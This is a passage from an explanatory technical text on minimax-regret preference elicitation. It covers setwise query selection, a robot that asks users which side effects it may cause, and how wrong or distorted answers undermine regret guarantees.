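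Let $T(S)$ again contain the policy that the system would adopt after each answer to $S$. Whatever her reward function is, she gives some answer to $S$, and the policy that follows loses at most $\mathrm{WR}(S)$. If the system offers her all of $T(S)$, she picks a policy at least as good as that one. So if $S^*$ has the lowest setwise maximum regret of all sets of $k$ policies, then

$$\mathrm{WR}(S^*)\le\mathrm{SMR}(S^*)\le\mathrm{SMR}(T(S))\le\mathrm{WR}(S).$$

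The best set to offer is therefore also a best query. The argument doesn't depend on what $S$ asks about, so it covers any question with $k$ answers, as in the Bayesian case. In the running example, the best pair is B and C, with a regret of 1 by both measures, and no other two-answer question can guarantee a lower regret.

The current-solution strategy has no comparable guarantee. For choices between options, the system asks the person to compare the minimax-regret option with the adversary's alternative. In the running example, it might ask "A or B?" If she says A, then $r_1$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ remain, and the system can still lose 9.

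Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five items shows a smaller shortfall. The fifth item, $x_5=(0.5,\,0.3)$, isn't the best for any weights, but as a compromise it has the lowest maximum regret, 0.5. The adversary's alternative is $x_4$.

| Pair | Setwise maximum regret | Worst-case regret after her answer |
|---|---|---|
| $x_4,x_5$ (current solution) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 0.10 | 0.07 |
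| $x_1,x_4$ (best) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Finding the best set is slow when there are many options, so Viappiani and Boutilier also use query iteration, which starts from the current solution and never returns a worse pair. In the table, query iteration moves from the first pair to the second and then to the third. In the running example, it stays at "A or B?"

Researchers are still studying how to handle uncertainty with a set of policies instead of a single policy. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) allows the possible MDPs to differ in transitions and starting states as well as rewards.

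### Asking what the system may change

People often specify a goal without listing everything that the system must leave alone. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others require the robot to move a box or open a door. The robot divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown. It treats an unknown feature as forbidden until the user permits the change, and it can send the user one query about up to $k$ features.

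It first works out which features could matter. It finds the best policy assuming it may change any unknown feature, and notes which ones that policy changes. Then it forbids changing different combinations of those features, finds the best policy for each combination, and adds any new features these policies change, repeating this until the list stops growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that this finds every policy that could be best under some set of permissions. In their example, the carpet, two boxes and one door matter, but another box and another door don't, because no best policy would change them.

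The regret of a query is the most that the robot could lose by asking it instead of another query of the same size. Suppose, with invented values, that the robot already knows a safe route worth 0 and has four better ones:

| Route | Permissions needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet | Carpet | 8 |
| Past the first box | First box, door | 6 |
| Past the second box | Second box, door | 5 |
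| Around the boxes | Door | 3 |

If the robot can ask about one feature, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, only the door was free to open, and the robot loses 3. If it asks about the door instead, it could miss the carpet route and lose 8. If it can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door. At worst, the user would have let it move the first box and open the door, which would have been worth 6 instead of 3.

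To avoid checking every combination, the algorithm starts with one query and finds the adversary's best policy against it. It puts the features this policy changes into a pool, considers further queries from the pool, and continues until the pool stops growing. It also skips any query that can't improve on an earlier one against the same adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is a minimax-regret query.

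Their short paper *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018) summarises the tests in a simulated navigation task. The algorithm always did as well as an exhaustive search, which quickly became impractical as $k$ grew. A heuristic adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier's work was even faster than the algorithm but sometimes missed the best query. Random queries led to considerably worse results than either the algorithm or the heuristic.

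The robot never changes a feature without permission, provided that its model describes every feature the user cares about. But the choice of query doesn't depend on how likely she is to grant permission. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she allows the robot on the carpet and a 90% chance that she lets it open the door. Minimax regret still selects the question about the carpet, even though asking it gains 0.08 on average and asking about the door gains 2.7.

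*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) does use a prior, for the case where the robot knows no safe route. It tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. In one example, two routes both need permission for feature 1, which the user grants with probability 0.5. One route also needs permission for feature 2 and the other for feature 3, each granted with probability 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. A rule that starts with the feature most likely to be permitted on the route most likely to be safe takes 2.24.

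### When an answer is wrong

Unlike the Bayesian approach, minimax regret lets the system state a limit on its loss without knowing how likely each reward function is. The limit holds only if the true reward function is still in the set, and one wrong answer can remove it. Suppose $r_2$ is true, but she answers "C" by mistake when the system asks "B or C?" The system adopts C and certifies a loss of at most 1, when the actual loss is 10. Later answers can't bring $r_2$ back. A Bayesian system that allows for a 10% error rate would keep some probability on $r_2$. Viappiani and Boutilier say the main limitation of minimax regret is that it can't handle noisy answers naturally.

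A designer can weaken the constraints that answers impose. If a person says she isn't sure whether a reward exceeds a threshold, Regan and Boutilier conclude only that the reward is close to the threshold. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) allows for up to a fixed share of all comparisons being wrong. In the running example, if the system allows for one mistake, a single answer to "B or C?" rules out nothing, and the system needs two matching answers before it can lower the limit to 1. If the person repeats her mistake, the limit is wrong again.

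*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) tested a minimax-regret method on 50 simulated people whose answers could be inconsistent. The method had lower worst-case regret than other methods from the literature, and its results worsened only mildly when the assumed model of the answers was wrong. This suggests the method tolerates moderate errors, though real people may make different mistakes from simulated ones.

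Even careful answers can lead the system to rule out a person's true preferences if it misunderstands how people choose. Standard gambles are vulnerable to this because people don't always weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities. If she treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%, she prefers the middling outcome to the even gamble whenever it is worth more than 4, but the system concludes that it is worth more than 5. The 2026 paper on preference elicitation gives similar cases, in which a system that assumes expected utility rules out the true preferences of people who follow *cumulative prospect theory*, a model with distorted probabilities. Allowing for a few wrong answers helps little, because the errors are all in the same direction.

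The limit also applies only to the policies that were available when the system calculated it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns heart transplants, needs to learn the preferences of several stakeholders and reuse them as the available policies change. It notes that a regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another. One remedy is to measure regret over every possible direction of preference. If $u$ is the person's true vector of weights, $\hat u$ is the estimate, and both have length 1, the largest loss from acting on the estimate is

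$$1-u\cdot\hat u=\tfrac12\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2.$$

Therefore, if this regret is below $\varepsilon^2/2$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true weights. The system can then reuse the weights for new policies, but it has to learn every weight accurately, including those that don't affect its current decision.
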